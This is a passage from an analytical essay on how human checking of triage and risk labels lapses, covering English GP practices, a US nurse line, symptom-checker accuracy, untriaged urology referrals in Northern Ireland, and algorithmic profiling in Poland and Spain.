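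The Royal College of General Practitioners (2026) replied that a clinician must review such reports before anyone decides whether they need action. It pointed to guidance from the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, which calls for supervision, training and audit where non-clinical staff handle clinical letters, but conceded that guidance "does not in itself ensure safe practice". The guidance calls for checking that seems not to have happened at the front desk, although the coroner's report does not say whether clinicians at this practice had ever read the 111 summaries.

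A reviewer can also spot the mistake but fail to correct it. *Hailey Thompson* (Pemberton, 2025) describes a call about a 22-month-old girl who seemed to have had an allergic reaction to an antibiotic. A care navigator, an administrative worker at a call centre, passed it to a pharmacist who was not competent to deal with children's medicines. The pharmacist replied saying so, but outside the medical records system, and the child missed a review of her antibiotics. The jury found that this did not contribute to her death. A count of the tasks clinicians had opened would still have included this one.

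Other requests arrive by a route that nobody sorts. Mutch's *Allan Hamilton* (2024) describes a man who emailed his practice about breathing difficulties and got no reply for three days. He died of pneumonia two days after the reply, and the coroner found that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day of his email. The practice had no system for tracking emails and no clear way of triaging them. The Pike Practice's *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024) objects that it had never encouraged patients to use email and had a clearly defined triage system for calls and online forms. Both accounts can be true, because a practice could review every call and form, and report a checking rate of 100%, while leaving an email unread.

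Coroners see only cases that end in death, but research on ordinary practices also finds little training. Stockwell, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of the general practice receptionist role and online services*, observed eight English practices for 45 to 76 hours each. Receptionists there handled online requests mostly without formal training and learned from one another, which led to inconsistent work. One patient liked email because it went "to the horse's mouth rather than the receptionist", unaware that receptionists handled emails too. In *English general practice in a period of change*, staff themselves described inadequate training and low confidence as problems.

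*Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (Ban, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), a review of 29 British studies, helps explain how receptionists came to do triage. Booking appointments is clerical work as long as there are enough of them. When they run short, the receptionist has to choose who gets one, usually without structured support. In two of the studies, GPs still regarded these wider duties as non-clinical. A GP who thinks of sorting as clerical has little reason to check it. In such a practice, the receptionist's job turned into triage without anyone appointing a reviewer, so there was no checking to decline.

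Even when a clinician reviews the requests, the review may not be thorough. GPs told HSSIB that they had little specific training in making decisions from a written form, and that working through many requests caused "decision fatigue". Some distrusted the forms so much that they insisted on seeing or speaking to every patient, which is a thorough check but uses up the time the forms were meant to save. There seems to be no published count of how often English practices review the sorting, so it is unclear whether the share reviewed is rising or falling.

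### What a physician's second look changed

A study of a nurse line gives a better idea of what review can change. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) followed calls to a large health system in Minnesota and Wisconsin from October 2020 to July 2024. A nurse took each call, and software recommended anything from calling an ambulance to care at home. The nurse could then ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. The physician usually relied on the nurse's account and only occasionally spoke to the patient.

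The physicians gave a recorded opinion on 15,196 calls. The numbers in the table's last column are approximate because some patients' records contain more than one outcome.

| Physician's opinion of the software's advice | Calls | Went to an emergency department within 72 hours | Admitted, kept for observation or transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 8,515 (56.0%) | 6,195 (73%) | 598 (7.0%) |
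| Made it less urgent | 5,164 (34.0%) | 1,656 (32%) | 131 (2.5%) |
| Made it more urgent | 1,517 (10.0%) | 1,103 (73%) | 103 (6.8%) |

Without the review, the 1,517 callers in the last row would have kept the less urgent advice. A caller told by the software to see somebody within three days might have waited that long. A delay would probably have done most of them little harm, since 88.5% of those who went to an emergency department were sent home. About 103 did need hospital care of some kind. Some of these would have gone in anyway, because nearly a third of the patients who received less urgent advice from the physician still went in. The review therefore saved fewer than 103 callers from a dangerous wait. The study did not examine deaths, intensive care or missed diagnoses, so the number can't be narrowed further.

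The physicians also gave less urgent advice to 131 patients who were then admitted to hospital or transferred to another one. These decisions were not necessarily mistakes, since a patient may have become worse after the call, or the physician may have replaced an ambulance with a car journey to the same hospital. But a physician's review can introduce under-triage as well as correct it, and these physicians lowered the urgency more than three times as often as they raised it.

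Some of the changes counted in the 10% reflect the clinic's opening hours, so the figure is not the software's rate of under-triage. When a patient needed to be seen within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the physician had to choose between sending the patient to an emergency department and accepting a longer wait. The physicians also had no standard protocol and differed in how much risk they would tolerate, so another group might have changed more labels or fewer.

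The figure is even less suitable for other services, because the nurses chose which calls to refer. The physicians heard about 4,300 calls a year, roughly one in a hundred at the line's current volume of more than 400,000. The health system had encouraged nurses to ask when the software recommended immediate care, as it did in 11,114 of the 15,196 calls, and most of those labels had little room to rise. If every increase came from the other 4,082 calls, the physicians raised 37% of them. But the nurses presumably asked about those calls because something worried them, so 37% would be far too high for all the calls with less urgent labels. Neither percentage can be used to estimate how many of the 400,000 calls physicians would raise.

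The second opinion depended on staff recognizing when to ask for one. A nurse's training can help her notice that "see a doctor within three days" sounds too slow, but a receptionist with the same telephone line to a physician might not know when to call.

### Error rates that depend on the definition

Few studies have directly measured how often primary-care triage tools are wrong. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies that tested such tools prospectively on real patients, and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the results may not apply to the newer machine-learning systems that some practices use. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the four studies did not all measure the same thing.

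| Country | Compared with | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A physician's triage | A missed urgent case with potential for harm | 2% (9 of 581) |
| Netherlands | A nurse's telephone triage | Advice not to call a doctor when the nurse advised calling | 11% (14 of 126) |
| United States | Emergency visits in the next 48 hours | No emergency advice for a patient who then made such a visit | 12.5% (2 of 16) |
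| Finland | A nurse's triage | Any level less urgent than the nurse's | 17.2% (151 of 877) |

In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024) asked patients at 18 Finnish health centres to answer a symptom checker's questions on arrival. A nurse then made a first assessment of each patient before seeing the tool's recommendation. The tool matched the nurse exactly for 471 of the 877 patients, chose a more urgent level for 255 and a less urgent one for 151, so its error rate depends heavily on whether a more urgent level counts as an error.

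Of those 151 cases, the researchers classed 130 as safe despite the lower level. The other 21 were potentially unsafe, because the nurse thought the patient needed urgent care but the tool recommended non-urgent care or self-care. Counting only these 21, which is close to the Canadian definition, lowers the under-triage rate from 17.2% to 2.4%. A panel then reviewed the 21 cases and found no sign that any patient's safety had suffered, which would make the rate zero. Five of the panel's nine members had helped develop the tool, so an independent panel would be more convincing. Depending on the definition of under-triage, the same patients and software can yield a rate near either end of the published range.

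The four rates also have different denominators. The American rate is a share of the patients who went to an emergency department, while the other three are shares of everyone assessed. A tool that misses two of 16 emergencies among 1,000 patients has under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies but 0.2% of the patients. A practice manager comparing two products could easily choose the worse one by confusing these two kinds of percentage.

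Alamoudi and colleagues also recalculated the results of three of the studies using one common question, whether the patient needed a professional at all. The pooled under-triage rate was 5.9% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 32.6%). That interval is too wide to be much help in deciding how much checking a tool needs. None of the studies assessed harm to patients or tested whether the tools made more errors for some social groups than for others.

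### Why an untrained sorter can't supply the missing check

If a practice relied on its receptionists to catch the software's mistakes, since they read the requests anyway, this would raise the checking rate *r* in the formulas given at the start, but the detection rate *d* would be low. In the same office, with 1,000 labels a day of which 20 are wrong, a receptionist who recognised one in ten of the errors she read would correct two a day by reading every request. A clinician who recognised eight in ten would correct as many by reading 125 requests at random. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a receptionist's detection rate would have to be very high before her reading could replace a clinician's.

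A receptionist can see that a form is blank or that a patient has written "chest pain", but she will find it much harder to recognise a wrong routine label when the words are undramatic or the danger comes from a combination of two facts. Ban and colleagues found that patients are often reluctant to tell receptionists about their symptoms, so she may also have less information than a clinician would.

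Systems can fail to show staff the relevant history, whether or not the staff are trained. *Thomas Mallinson* (Shaw, 2025) describes a 79-year-old man with gastroenteritis whose wife contacted his practice, 111 and 999 repeatedly over four days. Call handlers received no alert about earlier contacts for the same illness. Each new contact could look like an ordinary case of vomiting and diarrhoea, but together they showed that he was not getting better. The coroner concluded that he would most likely have survived with timely admission to hospital.

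Experience would help sorters if they found out what happened to the patients, but they seldom seem to. The outcome often appears weeks later, in a consultation or a hospital letter that the receptionist has no reason to read. Staff at the practices HSSIB visited admitted that they did not always report incidents in which online tools had harmed, or could have harmed, patients. In the Hailey Thompson case, the pharmacist received no direct feedback and took no part in reviewing what had gone wrong, because the practice did not employ the pharmacist directly. A receptionist who marks 50 worrying requests as routine and hears no complaints will probably conclude that her judgement is good and teach the next receptionist to sort the same way.

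Receptionists can still learn a short list of warning signs for particular dangers. Ban and colleagues found studies of training on stroke and domestic violence, for example. A receptionist who has known a patient for years may also notice a change that a doctor meeting them for the first time would miss. This knowledge helps receptionists move people up the queue, but it gives much less assurance that the people left in routine slots belong there.

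### Whether software makes lay sorting safer

Supporters of structured tools can reply that the tools should be compared with a receptionist working alone, not with a doctor. With software, every patient gets the same questions, and none is forgotten because someone is waiting at the desk. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* includes a fictionalised case, based on a real one, in which a distracted receptionist forgot to put a breathless woman on the doctor's call-back list, and the woman died that afternoon. In Hailey Thompson's case, the coroner heard no evidence that the care navigator had any algorithm, training or list of which staff could deal with which problems. Under a simple rule that sent every suspected drug reaction to the duty doctor, her case would not have gone to the pharmacist.

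The Finnish results partly support this reply. Patients without clinical training answered the questions themselves, and 97.6% of the recommendations were safe by the researchers' definition. When the tool was wrong, it usually recommended care that was too urgent, which is less dangerous than the opposite error. The Canadian tool identified all ten emergencies among the patients tested, but with so few cases, a tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would do the same about once in 18 tests.

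Neither result shows that software sorts requests better than a receptionist, because nobody asked receptionists to sort the same patients without it. A direct test would give receptionists a set of past requests, half with the software's suggestion and half without, and compare their choices with a clinician's. I expect the software to help with common complaints, where the right questions are well known. It might do harm when a receptionist would have worried about a message on her own but stops worrying because the software labels it "routine". Ban and colleagues report a similar concern, that symptom checkers will make decisions more consistent but lose useful context.

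The Finnish tool also covered only 15 complaints, such as coughs, sore throats and painful knees. It did not cover chest pain or a changing patch of skin, so its results don't show how it would have handled the requests from Mr Simpson or the patient with skin cancer. Every patient in the study then saw a nurse with at least two years' experience of triage. A practice that used the 97.6% figure to justify stopping clinicians from looking at requests would be removing a safeguard that was in place when the researchers measured that figure.

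## Hospital referrals that no specialist reviewed

A GP who refers a patient to a hospital specialist usually states how urgent the referral is. The GP has often examined the patient but knows less than the specialist about which symptoms can't wait, so hospitals ask a specialist to read each referral and confirm or change its urgency. At the Southern Health and Social Care Trust in Northern Ireland, almost 800 urology referrals never had this review, and the patients waited at the urgency their GPs had chosen. Nobody involved was trusting a computer too much, because GPs had set the labels, but a wrong label that nobody reviews delays the patient just as long when a program sets it.

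According to the Department of Health's *Health Minister welcomes the Urology Services Inquiry report* (2026), the then health minister announced the public inquiry that examined the case on 24 November 2020, the panel heard evidence between June 2022 and June 2024, and the final report came out on 24 June 2026. The inquiry covered much more than triage, including surgery, follow-up and the conduct of the Trust's managers and Board.

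### From the GP's letter to the waiting list

Suppose a man tells his GP he has seen blood in his urine. The GP suspects an infection and marks the referral as routine. A urologist reads the letter, notices that the man is 68 and smokes, and changes the label to "red flag", the Northern Irish term for suspected cancer. The man is then placed ahead of all the routine patients. The urologist's review takes a few minutes and is the only check on the GP's initial judgment. Without it, the man might wait more than a year.

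The Trust's written rule required a consultant to triage each referral within a set time. When a consultant did not return a referral, administrative staff put the patient on the waiting list at the urgency the GP had given, as a workaround. The GP's label became the default, much as Category 3 did for ambulance calls that no clinician had validated.

The workaround was understandable, because patients would otherwise have had no place in the queue until the consultant triaged them, and a GP's opinion is a much better guide to urgency than nothing. It protected most patients from a worse outcome, but it also let the hospital go on booking appointments even when no one had done the triage.

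### The warnings and the discovery

The consultant was Aidan O'Brien, who had worked at the Trust since 1992. BBC News' *Urology inquiry* coverage of his evidence mentions a list of 253 untriaged letters going back to December 2014. The eventual count was about three times that number. He said nobody offered him support after a meeting where others raised concerns about his work.

ITV News' *Urology inquiry* (2022) reports evidence from a Mr Haynes, who helped to report five serious adverse incidents involving patients of the consultant Mr O'Brien. The Trust had looked back over Mr O'Brien's work after a 64-week delay in triaging one referral, and there were a "significant number" of untriaged referrals in his office cabinet.

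Dr Neda Chada, whom the Trust appointed to investigate, found that people in the Trust had had opportunities before 2016 to raise concerns about his work, but had not taken them in a consistent or planned way. According to BBC News' *Urology inquiry* report from the third day of public hearings, in November 2022, almost 800 referrals had gone untriaged, 24 patients were moved up to red flag when their referrals were eventually reviewed, and a further five people received a late cancer diagnosis.

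The Irish News' *Striking similarities across Northern Ireland health service scandals* (2021) gives different numbers. It describes a leaked review, signed off in May 2020, that covered 700 referral letters in a filing cabinet, 30 of them suspected cancers. The two counts may cover different periods, or the newspaper may have rounded. The word "further" in the BBC's account implies that the five late diagnoses were separate from the 24 upgrades, but this is uncertain. If they were separate, and all five labels had been too low, 29 referrals needed a higher priority.

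| Count used | Referrals needing red-flag priority | Untriaged referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News, upgrades only | 24 | about 800 | 3.0% |
| BBC News, upgrades and late diagnoses | 29 | about 800 | 3.6% |
| The Irish News | 30 | 700 | 4.3% |

By any of these counts, the GP's label was good enough for at least 95 patients in 100, so the choice between them makes little difference here. But the counts come from a hearing and a leaked document, and are not findings of the inquiry. Aiken PR's *Urology Services Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry's press release, says that patients suffered serious harm, including failures in diagnosis, but does not mention triage.

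The 3% also leaves out some wrong labels, because it counts only patients who moved up to red flag. It misses patients who should have gone from routine to urgent and those whose GP had set the priority too high. If those upgrades to red flag were all correct, the error rate *p* in the formulas given at the start was at least 3% for these referrals, and may have been a good deal higher. But the people who reviewed the backlog may have been unusually cautious because they knew these patients had already waited too long, and any unnecessary upgrades would make the 3% too high.

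### Whether he had time

Mr O'Brien told the Trust's investigation that between 2015 and 2016 he "didn't have the time to triage". He also said he was surprised that so few cases had moved up in priority. This remark could help his defence, since it suggests that the GPs had sorted most referrals well. It is also rather damaging, because a consultant who expected more of the labels to be wrong had more reason to check them.

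The plausibility of his claim about time depends on what triage involved. At an invented figure of three minutes each, 800 referrals would take 40 hours, or about one working week spread over two years. At 20 minutes each, also an invented figure, they would take about 267 hours, but that would allow for looking up old results, ordering a scan and writing to the patient. It is hard to believe that a consultant could not find 40 hours in two years, but his claim is quite plausible if the work took 267.

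Some evidence suggests that he triaged thoroughly when he did it. According to The Irish News, the leaked review noted his "higher care/triage standards" for some patients. But a thorough reviewer can miss more wrong labels than a hasty one because he reads fewer referrals. Suppose 90 referrals arrive in a week, three have labels that are too low, and a consultant has three hours to review them. If he spends 20 minutes on each, he reads nine. Picking them in no particular order, he will catch about one wrong label every three weeks, even if he never makes a mistake. At two minutes each, he could read all 90 and catch more than two wrong labels a week, even if he recognised only 80% of them.

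The thorough method does more for the nine patients, who may get their scan before their first appointment. But if he chose those nine because their GPs had already marked them as urgent, he would catch almost no under-triage, since most under-triaged letters are marked routine.

Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, reading these referrals was fairly clearly worthwhile. With an error rate of 3% and a detection rate of 80%, a consultant should read a referral if the loss from a wrong label is more than about 42 times the value of the time spent reading. If reading takes three minutes, the loss has to exceed the value of about two hours of a consultant's time, and the loss from a late cancer diagnosis surely does. The consultant's best argument is that the time would have come from other patients, some of whom already had a cancer diagnosis, and that the Trust should not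 have left him to choose between those patients and the newly referred ones.

His lawyers made a similar argument at the hearing. Gerard Boyle KC asked why the urology service had been so seriously short of resources for decades, and why the Trust had not found more support. Mr O'Brien said that the service was never properly established, according to BBC News' *Urology Inquiry* report of his first appearance as a witness.

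The inquiry's conclusions partly support both sides. It found that Mr O'Brien was a skilled surgeon who did not set out to cause harm, and that the Trust failed to recognise him as a "doctor in difficulty" or to manage him. Its chair, Christine Smith KC, said that people had known about problems with his practice for years but never dealt with them satisfactorily. The inquiry criticised professionals who worked in silos and undue deference to senior staff. Its harshest criticism was of the Board, which had no effective assurance about the quality of care. These findings do not establish whether he could have found the time, and it is unclear from the press release whether the panel accepted that part of his account.

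In *Trust welcomes Urology Services Inquiry Report Publication* (2026), Southern Trust's medical director apologised and said the Trust regretted missing opportunities to intervene.

### Why the waiting list looked normal

If the Trust had refused to list patients before triage, the failure would have been hard to overlook. The backlog of referrals awaiting a decision would have grown every week, and patients and their GPs would have rung to ask why they had heard nothing. The workaround prevented most of this, because every patient had a place on the list and a label, and appointments continued.

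A routine label that a consultant has confirmed looks the same as one that nobody has checked, unless the hospital records which letters were read. The override rate would also have done little to show that consultants had stopped reading. Suppose a consultant who reads every letter upgrades 3% of them to red flag. With 30 referrals a month, that is about one upgrade a month, and it falls to zero if the consultant stops reading. But a consultant who reads every letter would also have no upgrades in about two months out of five, just by chance.

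Wrong labels also took a long time to discover. If the 800 built up evenly over 2015 and 2016, about eight referrals went untriaged each week. In the 64 weeks that one patient waited for triage, roughly 490 patients would have joined the list without a specialist's review. The five late diagnoses averaged about one every five months and probably came from different GP practices, so each practice would have seen only one and might have put it down to bad luck.

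Another Northern Irish inquiry examined the abuse of patients at Muckamore Abbey Hospital, which cared for people with learning disabilities, and found a similar problem. According to *The True Measure Of Society*, Mondaq's summary of the inquiry's June 2026 report, staff dealt with each injury individually, so the organisation could not recognise patterns.

A manager who suspected a problem could have checked 20 referrals for a consultant's signature or note, which needs no medical knowledge. If a quarter of all referrals were going untriaged, the chance that all 20 would have one is about 0.3%, so this check would almost certainly reveal the problem. Asking a specialist whether the labels on the same 20 referrals were right would be much less reliable. If 3% of labels were wrong, there would be a 54% chance of finding no errors, and the manager would be falsely reassured.

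Nobody seems to have made this second check regularly. The Irish News describes an "astonishing lack of oversight and monitoring processes" around the triage of GP referrals, and says the leaked review refers to it throughout. Some people did know, however, because somebody compiled the list of 253 letters and somebody raised it with the consultant. The workaround made the problem seem less urgent, since every patient on that list could also be on the waiting list, apparently in the right place.

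### Rasmussen and the pressure of work

Procedural drift is an obvious candidate for explaining all this. Three well-known accounts of it make different predictions.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the most general explanation of this decline in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation runs out of money, the staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and staff, who look for easier ways of doing things, push it away from the workload boundary. Both pushes move everyday practice towards the accident boundary, which people can seldom see until they have crossed it.

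He added that this is worst in systems with several layers of protection. If one layer fails, the others usually prevent an accident, so the person who let it lapse sees no bad result.

According to the account, checking will erode gradually under pressure of work, through small decisions that each make sense to the person making them, and with no obvious effect at first. Much of this fits the case. Mr O'Brien said he was short of time. The GP's earlier label was usually good enough, and no harm followed most of the omissions. The booking staff's decision also made sense to them.

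The timing is less convincing evidence of a slow decline. The list of letters went back to December 2014, and the undictated clinic notes that the Trust also found, which affected 668 patients, went back to November 2014. Two kinds of paperwork falling behind within a month of each other looks more like one person becoming overloaded than a slow change in how a department does triage. But the dates may only show how far back somebody searched. According to The Irish News, the leaked review revealed concerns about his work that went back "decades", which would fit either a slow decline or a consultant who had never kept up with his letters.

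The pressures Rasmussen described should have affected the other urologists in the department, who had the same managers and the same long waiting lists. The published accounts of the backlog concern only one consultant. If his colleagues triaged their referrals on time, workload pressure can't be the whole explanation. Most of this uncertainty could be resolved with monthly figures for the share of referrals each consultant triaged, going back to the 1990s if possible. A gradual fall among all the consultants would support Rasmussen's explanation. If only one consultant's share fell, and it fell suddenly, that would suggest something had happened to him.

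### Vaughan and the acceptance of warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how engineers dealt with damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage. When engineers found some after an early flight, they analysed it, concluded that the margin of safety was still adequate and approved further flights. They did the same when they found more damage after later flights, and each approval became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It does not require anyone to break a rule knowingly, and in her account the engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures.

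Applied to referrals, her account predicts that the people involved will stop seeing untriaged referrals as a problem. It also predicts that they will have explained each sign of trouble, probably in writing, and agreed that it was acceptable.

Vaughan's term describes the consultant's omissions poorly, because colleagues and managers saw them as a problem and told him so. Mr Haynes was equally clear about a different complaint, that the consultant's private patients had their procedures too soon. "You don't need a rule to tell you it's not right," he told the inquiry. Dr Chada concluded that Mr O'Brien had scheduled nine private patients earlier than their clinical needs called for, though Mr O'Brien disputed the treatment dates and denied giving anyone an improper advantage. His colleagues and managers had not come to regard the behaviour as normal. They may have come to expect that nobody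 would stop it, which is a different belief that Vaughan's term does not describe very well either.

The workaround fits her account better. Booking staff first list a patient at the GP's urgency as an exception, when a letter is late. After some months without complaints, they do it routinely, and nobody needs to hide it or feel uneasy about it.

Her book also describes how large organisations lose information between their parts, even when nobody conceals anything. Booking staff could have known which letters had not come back but not what a urologist would have found in them, while urologists would have known how to assess the letters but not which ones were outstanding. The Irish News reports that officials contained problems for decades and did not pass them up to the "top table", which is consistent with the inquiry's criticism of professional silos and of the Board.

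Normalisation is easier to see in a case from New Zealand. The Health and Disability Commissioner investigated urology at the Southern District Health Board, which is unrelated to the Southern Trust, after four patients complained. The Commissioner found that referrals exceeded the service's capacity, even though staff had tried to tighten the triage criteria. Scoop's *Standard of urology services 17HDC02066* reports that clinicians and the public came to expect delays, "which became normalised". The service booked one patient for a bladder examination on 19 July 2016, but did it only after a gynaecologist sent an urgent referral on 31 January 2017.

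Staff in New Zealand were apparently still triaging, but they responded to the shortage by changing the criteria so that a patient had to be sicker to get the same label. A reviewer could not have detected this from a log of completed triage, although such a log would have been enough to find the whole problem in Northern Ireland.

The phrase "the normalisation of deviance" has become common in official reports. According to Mondaq, the Muckamore inquiry also used it to explain some of the abuse it found. An investigator who knows that something went wrong for years can nearly always say that people had come to accept it. Testing that explanation means checking whether people said at the time that it was acceptable, and in the Southern Trust some of them plainly said it was not.

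### Amalberti and the violations that managers tolerate

*Violations and Migrations in Health Care* (René Amalberti, Charles Vincent and colleagues, 2006) observes that hospital staff break rules all the time, often because doing so helps both them and the organisation. A violation that saves time or lets the hospital treat more patients tends to become an established practice that is officially forbidden but that everybody tolerates. Managers know about it and benefit from it, so they do not enforce the rule. Some individuals then go further than their colleagues, and they are hard to stop because nobody can say any longer where the real limit is.

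Their account predicts that managers will know about the violations and benefit from them, which fits the workaround very well. The Trust had a rule that a consultant should triage every referral, but its staff got round the rule in a way that kept patients moving onto the list. To enforce it, managers would have had to confront a senior surgeon and possibly look for another urologist, while a visible backlog of unlisted patients built up.

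In the paper, however, the tolerated practice spreads first and the extreme individual comes later, whereas in the Southern Trust one consultant was already failing to return letters when staff found a way to manage without them. The workaround then made it easier for the backlog to grow, so the consultant's behaviour and the workaround may have influenced each other. It would help to know what share of referrals he returned in the months before and after the workaround began. If that share fell further once patients were being listed anyway, the workaround had removed one of his reasons to triage.

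All three accounts seem to explain the organisation's actions better than the consultant's. Too much work and too little help may be enough to explain what he did, and the inquiry's phrase "doctor in difficulty" is consistent with that. The hospital's conduct needs more explaining, because the number of untriaged letters kept rising after it knew about at least 253 of them.

A reviewer was in post and the procedure named him, but he checked none of these referrals, so the case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failing review described at the beginning. It would take evidence from before December 2014 to show whether his checking had declined over a long period or he had never checked letters that looked routine.

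### The written rule afterwards

The Southern Trust now has a newer rule, a "Triage Process" of March 2023. NIPSO (2025), a decision by Northern Ireland's public services ombudsman on one patient's complaint, lists it among the standards the ombudsman applied. An ombudsman can therefore hold the Trust to a specific document when a patient complains. Few patients will complain that nobody triaged their referral, though, because they rarely know. The new rule is also weak reassurance, because the Trust had one before.

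Officials also did not always keep the written rules under review. The ombudsman's wider investigation of waiting lists, *Forgotten*, looked at the Integrated Elective Access Protocol, which governs how Northern Ireland's trusts handle referrals and waiting lists. In a follow-up report, the ombudsman said the investigation was prompted partly by concerns about "a significant lapse" in reviewing this protocol. Staff who work from an outdated protocol have to adapt it to get anything done, which makes it hard to tell sensible adaptations from dangerous ones.

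Outside scrutiny was slow as well. The chief medical officer asked the regulator for a review of the urology service on 11 August 2022, and it produced reports in July 2023 and August 2024. The regulator says it shared both with the inquiry but did not publish them, out of respect for the inquiry's process (RQIA, 2026). There may be good legal reasons for such caution, but it meant that other hospitals with a similar workaround could not learn from the reports for two or three years. People had also "kicked around" the draft of the leaked review for "several years" before anyone signed it off.

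The inquiry's three main recommendations were a formal declaration that patient safety is the primary purpose of health care, a leadership development programme, and sustained investment in data. The investment in data is the most relevant to triage, provided that the data include a count of unreviewed referrals. The declaration would probably have changed little, because nobody in the Trust is likely to have thought safety was unimportant.

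### Townsville and requests for advice

Two other official investigations examined similar problems. In Australia, Queensland Health's *Investigation into urology services at Townsville University Hospital* followed concerns about delays between referral, diagnosis and treatment from January 2022 to July 2025, and considered whether staff had followed policies and procedures. A long delay does not by itself show that specialists had stopped reviewing referrals, because a specialist can triage a referral the day it arrives and the patient can still wait a year for an appointment. Comparing Townsville with the Southern Trust would require separate counts of the referrals that were not triaged and those that were triaged but then delayed.

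Queensland Health's *Terms of reference Health Service Investigation into Urology Services* includes an instruction to assess whether the measures staff introduced in response to the problems are effective and sustainable. This instruction would have been valuable in Northern Ireland. Most inquiries recommend a new check and finish before anyone can find out whether staff keep doing it.

In England, an interim HSSIB report covers "advice and guidance", in which a GP sends a specialist a question instead of referring the patient straight away. The specialist may reply with advice or say that the patient should come to the hospital. HSSIB found that the arrangement and its name vary from place to place. NHS England shared draft guidance during the investigation and is commissioning an outside evaluation that will cover patient safety. These findings do not show that staff skipped review steps,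 and while the guidance is still a draft, it would be hard to say which steps they had skipped.

Unanswered requests for advice could nevertheless be harder to notice than the Southern Trust's untriaged referrals. Staff there put untriaged patients on a waiting list at the urgency the GP had chosen. If a specialist never answers a GP's question, and local staff have no rule for turning unanswered questions into referrals, the patient is not on any hospital list. The hospital's waiting times would be unaffected, or might even look better. Only the GP's practice could notice the missing reply, and it would have to be keeping track of its requests.

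## Risk labels in job centres, policing, courts and insurance

In the medical cases, labels mostly determine how soon a patient gets care. In public administration and insurance, they often determine whether a person gets something at all, such as a training voucher, a police patrol or payment of a medical bill. For five such systems, there is some record of how officials handled the labels they received from software or a scoring formula. Job counsellors in Poland and police in Spain accepted nearly all of them, and doctors at one American insurer signed refusals in batches. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania and judges in Kentucky departed from the labels much more often, and the judges did so increasingly over the years.

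### Profiles of the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland's public employment service, with job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 data points. Staff recorded eight at registration, including age, disability and time out of work, and collected the rest in a computer-based interview. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. The first profile, with 2% to 5% of people, was for those likely to find a job quickly. The second, with about two-thirds, received the most resources. The third, with the remaining 30% or so, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

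Counsellors who disagreed with the computed profile could change it. Some accounts say they did so in 0.6% of cases, while AlgorithmWatch, drawing on early statistics, says "just under 1 in 100". Staff mostly had no time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Many counsellors seem to have accepted the software's profiles despite having a low opinion of it, so the low rate does not show that they trusted it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

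The override rate also leaves out anything a counsellor did before the software produced a profile. A man might say that he couldn't take early shifts because he looked after his mother and no bus ran before eight. The counsellor had to record his main obstacle to working as one of 22 fixed answers, and she could pick the one most likely to give him the profile she thought he needed. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. The ministry worried that applicants would steer the answers themselves, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes its advice that counsellors should hide the questionnaire and the answer choices from them. A counsellor who steered the answers overruled the software without logging an override, so the 1% rate may understate how much people influenced the profiles.

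In many areas counsellors effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. A national average of less than 1% of profiles changed could therefore include a few centres that changed 5% and many that changed none.

Poland no longer uses the system. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified the data in the law itself instead of leaving this to the government. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) also dates the tool from 2014 to 2019. The court's objection was unrelated to how rarely counsellors changed a profile. The published rate of these changes is a single figure from the early years, so it can't show a decline.

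### Risk levels for domestic violence in Spain

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén, its system for domestic violence cases, in 2007. The system covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the procedure. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, marking each as present or not. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme".

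The level determines what protection the police provide and when they must reassess her. The deadline is 72 hours at the extreme level but 60 days at the low one, so a label that is too low also delays the next routine chance to correct it, unless there is a new incident.

An officer can raise the level but can't lower it. Eticas, an algorithm auditor that had no access to the system's code or data, reports that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* also traces it to a 2014 study. In one place, Eticas restates it as 95% of police officers, which would mean something quite different. Officers would raise 5% of cases if each of them raised one case in 20, and they would then probably all be reviewing the levels. They would also raise 5% if one officer in 20 raised every case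 and the others raised none, but then hardly anyone would be reviewing the levels.

A rate from 2014 describes officers working with an earlier form and a different mix of labels. The ministry introduced a new version of the form in March 2019, with a separate scale for the risk of homicide. The mix of labels has also changed, although Eticas describes it as stable. In its figures, the share of active cases at the lowest level fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021. The share at medium risk or above rose from 5.8% to 12.9%, or from about 3,000 women's cases to about 8,900. The new form, more serious cases or officers raising levels more often could each explain this.

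There is weak evidence that officers came to rely on the score more. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that they relied on the automated result more than before when the pandemic increased their workload. A passage in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm involving AI, says that the 5% falls when officers feel overworked, and calls for audits to track human oversight over time. Neither source gives a second percentage to compare with the 5%. Even if the effect is real, it is a response to workload, so it could reverse when workload falls, and it doesn't show that officers lose the habit of checking as they get used to the tool.

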